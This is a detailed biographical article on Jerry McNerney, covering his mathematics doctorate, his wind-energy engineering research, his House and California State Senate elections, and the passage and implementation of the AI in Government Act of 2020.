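# Jerry McNerney: wind-energy mathematician, congressman and California state senator

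## What did Jerry McNerney do before he entered politics?

Jerry McNerney is an American mathematician, wind-energy engineer and Democratic politician. He was born Gerald Mark McNerney in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on 18 June 1951. He served in the US House of Representatives from 3 January 2007 to 3 January 2023, representing California's 11th district until 2013 and its 9th district after that. Since 2 December 2024 he has represented District 5 in the California State Senate, which includes San Joaquin County and the Tri-Valley, a group of cities east of San Francisco Bay.

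The House is the lower chamber of the US Congress, which makes federal law. Its 435 members are elected every two years, and their bills also need approval from the US Senate and, normally, the president's signature. The State Senate is the upper chamber of California's legislature. It has 40 members, who serve four-year terms, and it makes state law with the State Assembly and the governor. According to the California State Senate's *New Sen. Jerry McNerney Sees Region as Center for Innovation in Science*, McNerney served eight terms in the House. Serving the same 16 years in the State Senate would have taken only four elections.

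His biographies also list committees and caucuses side by side, which can mislead. A committee is an official body of a legislature that examines bills and can amend or stop them. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators with a shared interest, and it has no formal power over bills. According to the California State Senate's *Senator McNerney's Biography*, he chairs the Revenue and Taxation Committee, which gives him real influence over tax bills. He also co-chairs the Delta Caucus, whose members care about the Sacramento-San Joaquin river delta. In the House, he served on the Energy and Commerce Committee and belonged to the Artificial Intelligence Caucus.

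### From West Point to a doctorate

McNerney went to a military school in Hays, Kansas, and entered the United States Military Academy at West Point in 1969. He left in 1971 to protest US involvement in the Vietnam War. He then enrolled at the University of New Mexico, in his home city, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 1973, a master's in 1975 and a doctorate in mathematics in 1981. Those years come from the Biographical Directory of Congress, whose entry appears in Infoplease's *Jerry McNERNEY, Congress, CA (1951)*. *Math by the Minute on Capitol Hill* (2014), an article on his congressional office's website, describes him as the only member of either chamber of Congress at the time with a doctorate in mathematics.

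His dissertation, "A (1,1) Tensor Generalization of the Laplace-Beltrami Operator", is in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces using calculus.

The ordinary Laplacian measures how far a quantity at one point departs from its average close by. If f is the temperature on a flat metal plate with coordinates x and y, its Laplacian is ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂y². On a grid of points one unit apart, this is roughly the sum of the four neighbouring values minus four times the middle value. If the middle is 20 degrees and the neighbours are 20, 20, 22 and 22, the result is 84 − 80 = 4. The surroundings are warmer on average, so heat flows in and the point warms up. This is why the Laplacian appears in the equations for heat, sound and electric fields.

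That formula is for a flat surface. On a globe, one degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometres at the equator and zero at the poles, so adding up differences along the grid lines gives the wrong answer. The Laplace-Beltrami operator corrects for this by measuring distances and areas along the surface. It takes the gradient of f (the direction and steepness of its rise) and calculates how much the gradient spreads out or converges at each point. The result is the same in any coordinates, and the method works in any number of dimensions.

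A (1,1) tensor is a rule that turns one arrow into another at every point of a space. The rule is linear, so an arrow twice as long gives a result twice as long. In any coordinate system, it can be written as a square matrix whose entries can vary from point to point. Changing the coordinates changes the entries but not the rule. Physicists need laws that are likewise independent of the coordinate system, and *A Primer on Tensor Calculus* starts from that need.

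McNerney's supervisor, Alexander Stone, had already combined the two ideas. In *A Generalized Hodge Theory*, Eiseman and Stone (1974) inserted a (1,1) tensor, written h, into the Laplace-Beltrami operator. For an ordinary function, the new operator takes the gradient, applies h to it, and then applies the matching reverse operation, which also includes h. If h leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the classical operator. For example, suppose that on a flat plane h doubles the x component of every vector and leaves the y component unchanged. The new operator is then 4 ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂y² (up to a sign convention), so variation along x counts four times as much as before.

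Eiseman and Stone proved that the new operator is strongly elliptic exactly when h never turns a non-zero arrow into zero. Strong ellipticity is a technical property that makes the operator's equations well behaved. Under one more condition on h, they recovered a version of a classical theorem by the geometer W. V. D. Hodge. The theorem relates the number of holes of each dimension in the underlying space to the solutions of the equation obtained by setting the operator's output to zero.

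The University of New Mexico's *Math alumnus McNerney Wins Seat in California State Senate* confirms that McNerney wrote his thesis under Stone. Judging by its title, the thesis very probably grew out of this line of work, but the title does not show which theorems were McNerney's own.

### Sandia and U.S. Windpower

McNerney was working as an engineer before he finished his doctorate. He dates his start in wind energy to 1978 in Carrillo and McNerney's *Wind Energy and the Future* (2006), which his campaign manager posted on the political blog Daily Kos. He recalled that the technology was crude and that his colleagues suffered "just about any kind of failure imaginable". Gusts put random loads on the turbines and caused metal fatigue in ways engineers had not seen before. Blades often ran in or near stall, where air stops following the blade's surface and lift collapses. Control systems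 had to improve to handle these problems.

The first employer on his résumé is Sandia National Laboratories, a federal weapons and energy laboratory in Albuquerque, where he spent several years as a contractor. His biographies disagree about what he did there. He worked on national security programmes according to his author page in the New York Journal of Books, *Congressman Jerry McNerney Ph.D*, but on wind energy according to the Humanist's *US Rep. Jerry McNerney*. Sandia did both kinds of work, so both accounts could be right. The 1978 date suggests he did at least some wind work there, since it is years earlier than any date given for his next job.

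Sandia's wind programme was unusual in its focus on vertical-axis turbines. The laboratory worked on them through the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s (Sutherland, Berg and Ashwill, *A Retrospective of VAWT Technology*, 2012). Most were of the Darrieus type, which looks like a giant eggbeater standing on end. It takes wind from any direction, and its gearbox and generator can sit at ground level. Its big drawback is that its blades are about twice as long as those of a conventional turbine that sweeps the same area. Several companies commercialised Sandia's 17-metre design, including FloWind, which McNerney later advised.

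He moved from Sandia to U.S. Windpower as a senior engineer. The company built conventional turbines, whose rotors turn on a horizontal shaft, and ran large wind farms in the Altamont Pass, east of San Francisco Bay. It later changed its name to Kenetech, and its turbine business went bankrupt in 1996.

Sources seem to differ on when he joined the company. The New York Journal of Books gives 1985, but *Rep. Jerry Mcnerney*, a biography from his House years on the website of the publisher Springer Nature, says that he moved to California with his family in 1990, "accepting a senior engineering position" with the company.

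To reconcile them, McNerney may have joined U.S. Windpower in the east in 1985 and moved west with it in 1990. The company began in Massachusetts, and he mentions in the 2006 post that he was in that state when he saw *Rain Man*, a film released in December 1988. This is only a guess, as he could have been travelling. By December 1992 he was certainly publishing research from the company's address in Livermore, California.

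### The 1992 paper on smoothing

That research is the best direct evidence of what he did as an engineer. Utilities have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, but the output of a single wind turbine changes with every gust. A farm of many turbines should be steadier, because gusts do not hit all of them at once. To work out how much steadier, McNerney and Richardson (1992), in *The statistical smoothing of power delivered to utilities by multiple wind turbines*, derived a formula that estimates the behaviour of a whole group from that of one turbine.

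They worked with the power spectrum, which splits a fluctuating signal into slow swings and fast flickers and records how strong the variation is at each speed. The derivation rests on two assumptions:

- Each turbine's output is stationary, meaning that its average and the character of its fluctuations stay the same over the period in question. That is reasonable for a steady afternoon and poor for the arrival of a storm front.
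- A spatial coherence function relates each turbine to its neighbours. Coherence runs from 0, where the fluctuations of two turbines have nothing to do with each other, to 1, where they move in lockstep.

For N identical turbines, and ignoring the time a gust takes to travel between them, the standard textbook relation of this kind is:

S_N(f) = S_1(f) × [N + the sum of γ_ij(f) over every ordered pair of different turbines]

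Here S_1(f) is the spectrum of one turbine at frequency f, S_N(f) is the spectrum of the group, and γ_ij(f) is the coherence between turbines i and j.

Suppose, for example, that 100 equal turbines each produce 100 kilowatts on average, with a typical fluctuation of 20 kilowatts, or 20%. If the fluctuations are independent, the bracket equals 100, and the total fluctuates by 20 × √100 = 200 kilowatts around an average of 10,000, or 2%. If they are fully coherent, they add up to 2,000 kilowatts, and the relative fluctuation stays at 20%. If the coherence of every pair is just 0.1, the bracket becomes 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, and the total fluctuates by about 660 kilowatts, or 6.6%, more than three times as much as when the fluctuations are independent.

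McNerney and Richardson analyzed turbines running below rated power separately from those running at rated power. Below rated power, a turbine's output rises steeply with wind speed because the power in moving air grows with the cube of its speed, so a 10% increase in wind speed brings about a third more power. At rated power, the turbine is already producing the maximum it was built for, and a stronger gust adds little. McNerney and Richardson then compared the theory with measurements and reported "excellent agreement".

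Their employer had a commercial interest in telling utilities that wind power was steady, so later data from elsewhere are a useful check. Wan and Bucaneg (2002), in *Short-Term Power Fluctuations of Large Wind Power Plants*, recorded the output of a Minnesota wind plant with 138 turbines once a second for a year. (Wan worked at a federal laboratory, Bucaneg at the turbine maker Enron Wind.) The standard deviation of the change in output was under 0.2% of the plant's capacity from one second to the next, about 1% from minute to minute and about 10% from hour to hour. The larger, slower variations came from changes in the weather, which reach every turbine on the site.

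Their figures also show that combining output within one site may do little to smooth it. Four power lines collected the plant's output. If the four had fluctuated equally and independently, the variability of the total relative to its average would have been half that of a single line. In February 2000 it was 0.777 for one line and 0.773 for the whole plant, and in June it was slightly higher for the whole plant than for one line. Wan and Bucaneg call the reduction clear, which seems an overstatement. Adding a second plant about 200 kilometres away helped more, reducing variability by a further 5% to 20%. These results fit the structure of the 1992 argument, in which the amount of smoothing depends on coherence.

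Researchers are still working on the problem. *Collective and nonlinear structure of wind power correlations* (2026) analyses more than five years of data from 80 turbines spread over 20 kilometres. According to the paper, aggregation smooths output, but the statistics of the fluctuations quickly erode the apparent gain in predictability. *Wind farms as sensor arrays of turbulent boundary layer spatio-temporal flow structure* (2026) models the turbines as sampling points in turbulent air, so the total fluctuation depends on both the turbulence and the layout of the farm. McNerney and Richardson's coherence function was an earlier, simpler way to capture the same dependence.

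### Consultant and company founder

In 1994 McNerney became an energy consultant. His clients included Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility for much of northern and central California, and the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for power companies.

Sutherland and colleagues report in their retrospective that FloWind put more than 500 vertical-axis turbines into service, mainly in the Altamont Pass, and that the turbines' aluminium blades suffered from fatigue. In the 1990s the company planned to refit about 170 of its 19-metre machines with taller rotors carrying three fibreglass blades, which would have raised each machine's maximum output from 258 to 300 kilowatts. It built two prototypes, called Adam and Eve, but could not raise the money for a production run and closed. FloWind had hired contractors to help with engineering analysis. McNerney's dates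 are consistent with his being one of them, but he does not appear in the retrospective.

His last job in the industry was as chief executive of HAWT Power, a start-up he founded to manufacture wind turbines. HAWT stands for "horizontal axis wind turbine", the conventional design. The biographies don't mention a turbine model, customers or a closing date, so it is hard to say how far the company got before he turned to politics. He first ran for Congress in 2004. The Humanist also credits him with two wind-energy patents.

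McNerney's House-era biography says that his wind-energy work "contributed to" saving the equivalent of about 30 million barrels of oil, or 8.3 million tons of carbon dioxide. These figures come from his own side, with no calculation given, and they don't match very well. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 30 million barrels would release about 13 million tonnes. The lower figure looks more like emissions from natural gas, which would make sense, since McNerney himself wrote in 2006 that oil generates little of America's electricity. The barrels are probably just a unit of energy. The phrase "contributed to" also leaves open how much of the saving was due to him rather than to everyone else who built and ran the turbines.

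## How did he win, leave and return to elected office?

McNerney has run in ten general elections and lost only the first. The table shows his result and that of his main opponent, who was a Republican every time. His vote totals also appear in *Jerry McNerney*, an entry in JoinCalifornia, an online history of the state's elections.

| Year | Seat | Opponent | McNerney | Opponent's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
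| 2004 | House, 11th | Richard Pombo | 103,587 (38.7%) | 163,582 (61.3%) |
| 2006 | House, 11th | Richard Pombo | 109,868 (53.3%) | 96,396 (46.7%) |
| 2008 | House, 11th | Dean Andal | 164,500 (55.3%) | 133,104 (44.7%) |
| 2010 | House, 11th | David Harmer | 115,361 (48.0%) | 112,703 (46.9%) |
| 2012 | House, 9th | Ricky Gill | 118,373 (55.6%) | 94,704 (44.4%) |
| 2014 | House, 9th | Antonio Amador | 63,475 (52.4%) | 57,729 (47.6%) |
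| 2016 | House, 9th | Antonio Amador | 133,163 (57.4%) | 98,992 (42.6%) |
| 2018 | House, 9th | Marla Livengood | 113,414 (56.5%) | 87,349 (43.5%) |
| 2020 | House, 9th | Antonio Amador | 174,252 (57.6%) | 128,358 (42.4%) |
| 2024 | State Senate, 5th | Jim Shoemaker | 189,668 (52.9%) | 169,136 (47.1%) |

### Two races against Richard Pombo

In 2004 the 11th district combined suburbs east of San Francisco Bay with farmland in the Central Valley. Pombo, a conservative cattle rancher, had held his House seat since 1993. McNerney entered the race at his son's urging two weeks before the March primary, too late to have his name printed on the ballot, so his supporters had to write it in. He had no Democratic opponent, and his 1,667 votes were just enough to qualify him for the November election, which he lost to Pombo by almost 23 points.

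He began his second campaign in the autumn of 2005. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which helps the party's House candidates with money and staff, preferred Steve Filson, an airline pilot. According to the Cook Political Report's *CA-11*, party insiders thought McNerney was too liberal for the district, which leaned Republican by about three points, and that Filson fit it better. In June 2006 McNerney won the Democratic primary with 52.8% of the vote, to Filson's 28.5% and a third candidate's 18.7%. Capitol Weekly's *McNerney, enviros take down Richard Pombo* credits his win to the volunteer network he had built in 2004.

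By then Pombo had become a national target. He chaired the House Resources Committee, which writes many environmental laws, and he wanted to overhaul the Endangered Species Act. One draft of his bill would have given the Act an expiry date. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, started planning its campaign against him 13 months before the election. It assembled a coalition that organised volunteers and helped raise more than $1.5 million. The Daily Herald's *Environmentalists help defeat congressman* puts the groups' own spending at over $1 million.

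Pombo also faced a primary challenge from Pete McCloskey, a former Republican congressman who had helped write the Endangered Species Act. McCloskey lost two to one, but he made Pombo spend time and money on the primary, though primaries had never troubled Pombo before. In July, McCloskey endorsed McNerney. Pombo lost in November by 13,472 votes, so he would have won if about 6,700 of McNerney's voters had switched to him. McCloskey's supporters could have made up a good part of that number, though the returns don't show how they voted.

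Pombo also faced scandal over taking campaign contributions from the convicted lobbyist Jack Abramoff and directing campaign money to his wife and brother. The California Planning & Development Report argues that his environmental record led indirectly to his defeat. His views had not changed since he first went to Washington, and voters had kept re-electing him, but his record now attracted well-funded opponents who could attack him on everything else.

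That argument helps with a dispute that began right after the election. The president of Defenders of Wildlife called the result the environmental movement's biggest electoral victory in decades. In the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Environmentalists Run from Their Own Issues* (2006), David Ridenour replied that the groups had won by avoiding green issues. Both could be largely right, since people angry about the environment can fund a campaign about something else.

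The national mood also helped McNerney. Voters were turning against President George W. Bush, and Democrats won control of the House that year. But the national swing does not fully explain his win. Between 2004 and 2006, the Republican share of the House vote fell by about 6 points across California, while Pombo's share fell by 14.6. This comparison is rough because the statewide figure depends partly on who ran in each district. If Pombo's share had fallen only as much as the statewide share, he would have kept the seat with about 55% of the vote. The seat was the only one of California's 53 in the House to change parties.

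In June 2006, *California (04)* (2006), a set of election forecasts from Sabato's Crystal Ball, noted that Pombo had held over 12 times as much cash as McNerney at the end of March. It predicted that people would vote against Pombo more than for McNerney. After his win, McNerney similarly said he had known that if his side kept at it, "the missteps of these leaders would catch up with them".

The raw votes fit that reading. McNerney gained only about 6,300 votes on his 2004 total, while Pombo lost about 67,000. Turnout always falls when there is no presidential race, so the rise in McNerney's total is still impressive. His own contribution is clearest in the primary, which he won by 24 points against the national party's choice. He also increased his share to 55.3% in 2008 against a different opponent, which suggests that he didn't win the seat purely because of opposition to Pombo, although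 2008 was another good year for Democrats.

### Holding on, and moving to Stockton

McNerney survived the 2010 election, a bad one for Democrats nationally, by 2,658 votes. David Christensen of the American Independent Party, a small conservative party, took 12,439 votes, more than four times the margin, and may have kept Harmer from winning. If all of Christensen's supporters had chosen one of the other two candidates, Harmer would have needed about 61% of them to win. That is quite plausible given the party's politics, but some of them would surely have stayed at home. JoinCalifornia lists McNerney as the last House candidate in California to win with less than half the vote. Since 2012 the state has allowed only two candidates to advance to the November election, so the winner normally has a majority.

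California redraws its districts every ten years, after the census. The map that took effect with the 2012 election put McNerney's home in Pleasanton outside the new 9th district, where he planned to run. The 9th included all of Stockton, most of which had been outside his old district, and leaned slightly more Democratic than his old district. House members don't have to live in their districts, but McNerney said he would move to Stockton, and eventually bought a home there. In the 2012 election, he beat Ricky Gill by 11 points.

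His 2014 win was much closer, probably because of lower turnout. The number of votes fell by 43% from 2012, with McNerney's total down 46% and the Republican total down 39%. He faced the same opponent, Antonio Amador, in 2016, when a presidential race nearly doubled the number of votes. His lead grew from under 5 points to almost 15.

### Retirement and the law firm

McNerney, aged 70, announced in January 2022 that he would not run again. The state had just adopted another new district map. Josh Harder, a Democrat who represented a neighbouring district, won the redrawn 9th that November.

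In his statement, as quoted in Contra Costa News' *Former Congressman Jerry McNerney to Run for State Senate* (2023), McNerney listed achievements such as a veterans' health centre in San Joaquin County, thanked his family and looked forward to "new opportunities to continue to serve", but did not mention the map or Harder. *Unpredictable candidate switch in local state races* (2024), from the Stockton news site Stocktonia, says that he stepped down "following redistricting". The timing makes a connection likely, but it is unclear whether he made way for Harder or was ready to leave anyway.

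On 14 June 2023, five months after McNerney's term ended, LaRowe (2023) reported in *Pillsbury Adds Ex-Calif. Rep. Jerry McNerney As Adviser* that he was joining the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman as a senior policy adviser. Pillsbury called him a "leading authority on artificial intelligence" and said he would advise clients on AI, cybersecurity, telecommunications and energy, including fusion and nuclear waste. The firm promoted his relationships in Congress and the Biden administration as an advantage for clients.

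McNerney was the third former member of Congress on what Pillsbury calls its "lawyer-lobbyist team", though he was not necessarily a lobbyist himself. The firm described his job as strategic guidance, and federal law bars former House members from lobbying Congress for a year after they leave. Pillsbury named no clients in its announcement, so it is hard to tell whose interests he was advising on.

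He kept some ties to that world after returning to office. As a state senator, he was at Pillsbury's Washington office for the signing of an agreement between the US-Qatar Business Council and the AI Trust Foundation, according to *One Foot in DC* by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. He is the foundation's chair emeritus.

### The switches of December 2023

State Senator Susan Talamantes Eggman had to leave the District 5 seat in 2024 because of term limits. Two Democrats were already running to replace her: Edith Villapudua, and Rhodesia Ransom, who worked for Harder. Edith's husband, Carlos Villapudua, was running for re-election to the State Assembly.

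At 4:28 pm on Thursday 7 December, a day before the filing deadline, Carlos announced that he and Edith would trade races. McNerney filed for the Senate race on Friday, ten minutes before the 5 pm deadline, according to Stocktonia's *A seismic shake-up in Stockton races* (2023), an opinion column. Ransom then left the Senate race to run against Edith for the Assembly.

Carlos Villapudua said he and Edith had discussed the idea for some time and weighed polling, the size of the Senate district and his advantage as a sitting legislator. Ransom accused them of trying to trick voters so that Edith could run unopposed.

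McNerney entered the race late, but he probably didn't improvise, and his side may have expected the switch. Contra Costa News reports that the Villapuduas' announcement prompted Eggman to call him. But in a video posted on Saturday 9 December, McNerney said Eggman had called "this last Monday", which would be three days before the announcement. Ransom also told Stocktonia that she and McNerney had talked about a possible switch, and that he knew she might change races too.

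McNerney said he was running because Carlos Villapudua "doesn't really represent my point of view on a lot of issues". Both men called themselves moderates, and each doubted that the other was one. The county Democratic committee had declined to endorse either Villapudua, and its members complained about the oil industry money that Carlos had accepted. McNerney entered the race too late to seek the committee's endorsement, but the smaller Stockton Democratic Club backed him.

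He also expected to get more done in a chamber of 40 than among "435 people who just want to fight each other all the time". Keith Smith, a political scientist at the University of the Pacific, told Stocktonia that moving from Congress to a state legislature is unusual. The State Senate district has more residents than a House district, even though the move looks like a demotion. It has close to a million, compared with about 760,000 for a House seat, according to *More former members of Congress win election for lower office this year* from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

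### Outside money

California limits donations to a candidate's own campaign, but outside groups can spend as much as they like if they don't coordinate with the candidate. In this race they spent heavily on both sides. California Environmental Voters, which had endorsed McNerney, said in its statement *Corporate polluters threatened by Jerry McNerney* that oil interests put $700,000 into promoting Villapudua. Transparency USA's *Nurses and Educators Supporting Mcnerney for Senate 2024* records $1,961,814 in spending for McNerney by a committee with labour, consumer and reproductive health sponsors. Much of that money went on television.

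After the primary, McNerney complained about "unlimited corporate money" and said that "the grassroots came out on top", the Pleasanton Weekly reported. His account leaves out the nearly $2 million that a committee spent on his behalf. The two figures don't show which side spent more, because the $700,000 covers only oil money and the committee's total may include spending on the November campaign.

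### How the top-two primary worked

California puts all the candidates for a state or congressional seat on one primary ballot, whereas in most states each party chooses its own nominee. Every voter can choose any candidate, and the top two go on to the November election even if they belong to the same party. Carlos Villapudua had won his Assembly seat in 2020 and 2022 by beating another Democrat in the general election.

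The California Secretary of State gives these results for District 5 in March 2024:

- Jim Shoemaker, Republican: 75,630 (43.7%)
- Jerry McNerney, Democrat: 57,435 (33.2%)
- Carlos Villapudua, Democrat: 39,958 (23.1%)

Shoemaker came first by more than 10 points because he was the only Republican, while the two Democrats split 56.3% of the vote. Smith and McNerney had both predicted this. McNerney called the primary "the critical race" because he expected whichever Democrat advanced to win in a district where 44% of registered voters were Democrats and 27% were Republicans.

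The number of candidates matters a great deal under this rule. If a second Republican had entered and taken half of Shoemaker's votes, each Republican would have had 37,815, fewer than Villapudua, and two Democrats would have met in November. Republican voters could then have decided the race, which might well have helped Villapudua, whom Smith described as more of a party outsider.

### November 2024

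McNerney campaigned on renewable energy, housing and water, and Shoemaker on crime, taxes and parental involvement in schools. Both wanted to protect the local water supply.

The result was closer than the March figures suggested. Two days after the election, McNerney led by just 591 votes, with more than 182,000 counted, according to Stocktonia. He correctly predicted that later ballots would favour him, since only about 30% of those in Alameda County had been counted. The Associated Press called the race on 15 November, when he led 184,012 to 162,659, as shown in KQED's *State Senate, District 5* (2024). The final result was 189,668 to 169,136, or 52.9% to 47.1%, according to the official statement of vote available from the American Presidency Project. Lower totals in the press, including KQED's, are partial counts.

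A party's combined primary vote is a poor forecast of its November result. Republican candidates together won just over half of the primary vote in McNerney's House district in 2012 and 2014, but he won both general elections. In 2024 the error was in the opposite direction, as the Democratic share fell by more than 3 points between March and November.

Both candidates thought Donald Trump's presidential campaign had brought out Republicans, and McNerney added that many Democrats had stayed home. Turnout can't be the whole explanation for McNerney's 3,523-vote loss in San Joaquin County, because the Democratic candidates in the county's two House races, Harder and Adam Gray, together beat their Republican opponents there by 11,700 votes on the same day. Harder had the advantage of being the sitting congressman, while McNerney had been out of office for almost two years.

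McNerney won because of the Alameda County part of the district, which he carried by 24,055 votes. That part includes Pleasanton, where he lived when he first ran for Congress. The Tri-Valley had been in a different State Senate district until the latest redistricting, so he very probably would have lost without the new map.

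## What did he do in sixteen years in Congress?

McNerney's main federal law is the AI in Government Act of 2020, which covers how US agencies adopt and manage AI. Most of his other work in Congress concerned veterans and energy. Democrats held the House majority for only half of his 16 years, from 2007 to 2011 and from 2019 to 2023. His two clearest legislative successes came under those majorities, in 2010 and 2020.

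### Committees

His California State Senate biography lists three House committees, without dates: Veterans' Affairs; Science, Space and Technology; and Energy and Commerce. A hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) shows he was on the Science Committee's energy subcommittee that June. According to The Humanist, he sat on both Science and Energy and Commerce in his seventh term, from January 2019 to January 2021. He probably served on Veterans' Affairs earlier, since his main veterans' law dates from 2010.

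Energy and Commerce was the most powerful of the three. It writes laws on energy, telecommunications, health care and much of climate policy. The Science Committee writes laws that set the goals of federal research programmes and authorise spending on them. A separate committee decides appropriations, although The Humanist attributes that job to the Science Committee. Veterans' Affairs handles laws on veterans' benefits and health care, and oversees the department that provides them.

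### Caucuses, and when he joined the AI one

McNerney's State Senate biography lists him as a former chair of the AI, Grid Innovation and Wi-Fi caucuses. The Humanist describes him as co-chair of all three and of a fourth caucus, on campaign finance reform.

Records from the time support describing McNerney as a "co-chair" of the AI Caucus. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched it in 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, according to *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, from Delaney's office. It aimed to inform policymakers about AI's technological, economic and social effects. Delaney and Olson were still its co-chairs in early December 2018, when both spoke at an event held by Axios (2018). In a statement from his office that day, *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, Olson thanked Delaney and said he would stay on in the next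 Congress.

Delaney left the House in January 2019. After that, GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* describes McNerney as "the new co-chair", so he almost certainly took over that year. He may have been an ordinary member before then. After Olson left Congress in 2021, McNerney co-chaired the caucus with another Republican, Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio.

The caucus was small and mostly educational. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the caucus had 24 members under McNerney and Olson. Under McNerney and Gonzalez, it started AI Across America, a series of forums on spreading AI education, training and research around the country, according to Vote Smart's *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*.

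In April 2018 McNerney also helped found the Congressional Freethought Caucus with Jared Huffman, Jamie Raskin and Dan Kildee. It promotes policy based on reason and science, defends the separation of church and state, and opposes discrimination against people with or without a religion. Huffman and Raskin co-chaired it. Members need not be atheists, and McNerney himself is a Roman Catholic.

### How the AI in Government Act passed

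McNerney introduced the bill, H.R. 2575, on 8 May 2019 with Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican from North Carolina. Vote Smart's *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019) carries their announcement. According to FedScoop, a bipartisan group of senators had already introduced a version in 2018 and did so again in 2019.

The House passed H.R. 2575 by voice vote on 14 September 2020, so there is no record of how each member voted. The House used a fast procedure for bills with broad support, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke against the bill in the debate, which the Congressional Record printed as *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation could save the government up to 1.2 billion working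 hours and $41 billion a year. He argued that President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI had not made agencies accountable for how they used AI. McNerney stressed expertise, governance plans and hiring.

The next day H.R. 2575 went onto the Senate's calendar, as LegiScan's *US HB2575* records, and it was still there in late October. Congress then included its contents in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a huge spending law enacted on 27 December 2020, rather than passing the bill separately.

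Before the Senate voted, Rob Portman, a Republican sponsor of the Senate version, had called the Act "the most significant AI policy change ever passed by Congress", according to Vote Smart's *House Passes Gardner, Schatz, Portman, Harris Bipartisan Legislation*. Congress had passed very little on AI by then. The Act covers only the government's own use of AI and, unlike some of McNerney's later work in California, places no duties on companies that build it.

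### What the Act required

The Act gave work to three agencies:

- **The General Services Administration (GSA)**, which buys goods and services for the government, had to run an AI Center of Excellence. The centre would bring experts together, publish information on agencies' AI projects and advise agencies on buying and using AI.
- **The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)**, the White House budget office, had to send every agency a memorandum within 270 days. This had to cover who is responsible for AI, how to remove barriers to using it while protecting civil liberties, and how to find and reduce discriminatory effects. It also had to include a template for agency plans. Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
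- **The Office of Personnel Management (OPM)**, which sets personnel policy, had 18 months to list the skills that AI jobs need, estimate how many AI staff each agency had, and forecast how many it would need in two and five years. It also had to create an occupational series for AI work or update an existing one. A series is an official job category, such as "computer science", which agencies use when they advertise and grade jobs.

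### Which duties the agencies met

GSA had the easiest job, because its centre already existed. In December 2023 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that GSA had established the centre (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). A later review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates the centre to autumn 2019, more than a year before the Act. McNerney told the House that his bill would "create" the centre. Carolyn Maloney, who managed the debate for the Democrats, more accurately said that the bill would codify it, meaning put an existing body into law.

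The other two agencies were late:

| Duty | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance | September 2021 | Issued March 2024, without the plan template |
| OPM list of AI skills | Mid-2022 | Issued July 2023 |
| OPM staff estimates and forecasts | Mid-2022 | Completed by April 2024 |
| OPM job series | Mid-2022 | Still missing in May 2024, according to GAO |

OMB's delay of two and a half years also held up other agencies, which could not write their plans until they had its guidance. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on government technology, criticised both offices at a hearing. MeriTalk quotes her as calling the administration "way overdue".

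OPM failed to create a job series for AI partly because it disagreed with the idea. It told the auditors that it did not want a single series, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) set out OPM's alternative. Because AI work is spread across many occupations, agencies would keep the existing series and could add "Artificial Intelligence" in brackets after the title of a job that consists mostly of such work. For example, a statistician could become a "Statistician (Artificial Intelligence)".

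Hinton argued that this met the Act's requirements. GAO disagreed the next month, because OPM had neither established a series nor updated one. GAO's reading of the text is better, but OPM's practical argument is reasonable. A data scientist at a hospital and an engineer working on drones may both use machine learning, yet need very different qualifications. The bracketed title can also help applicants find the jobs, which was the point of the requirement. McNerney had promised the House "a new occupational series", although his bill also allowed OPM to update an old one.

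### Where the Act stands in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations that GAO made in 2023. Three were based on executive orders, and GAO had closed them by July 2024. The fourth was for the Department of Transportation. The four did not include GAO's recommendations that OMB finish the plan template and OPM finish the job series under the Act. OPM has since been merging occupational series to simplify the system, as its *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* describes. That probably makes a new series for AI less likely.

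The requirement for government-wide guidance has lasted better. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and on 3 April OMB replaced its 2024 guidance. But OMB could not stop issuing guidance, because the Act requires updates every two years. The next is due by 3 April 2027, and GAO lists the requirement as running until 2037. GSA dated its own plan 30 September 2025 (Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*), 180 days after the new guidance.

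The enacted text, which Syfert carries online, ends the duty to run the AI centre five years after 27 December 2020, so the duty would have lapsed in December 2025 unless Congress renewed it. A GSA web page updated in October 2026 still lists "Centers of Excellence" in its menu, but this does not show whether the AI centre is still running.

Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It is hard to give the Act much credit for this, because OMB's guidance arrived only in March 2024 and AI use was also growing quickly outside government. The Act's clearer achievement is that each new administration has to publish rules for its own use of AI, whatever it thinks of the previous administration's rules.

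### Veterans

In 2010 President Obama signed into law McNerney's proposal for a panel to assess how the Department of Veterans Affairs treats traumatic brain injury. Bomb blasts had made this injury common among soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan. It can be hard to diagnose because its symptoms, such as memory loss, headaches and mood changes, have many other possible causes.

During the government shutdown of October 2013, he wrote a bill to keep paying veterans' benefits. It very probably did not become law, since the shutdown ended within days and made it unnecessary. In 2014, after revelations about long delays at VA hospitals and clinics, he was among the first members of Congress to call for Veterans Affairs Secretary Eric Shinseki to resign. Shinseki stepped down that May.

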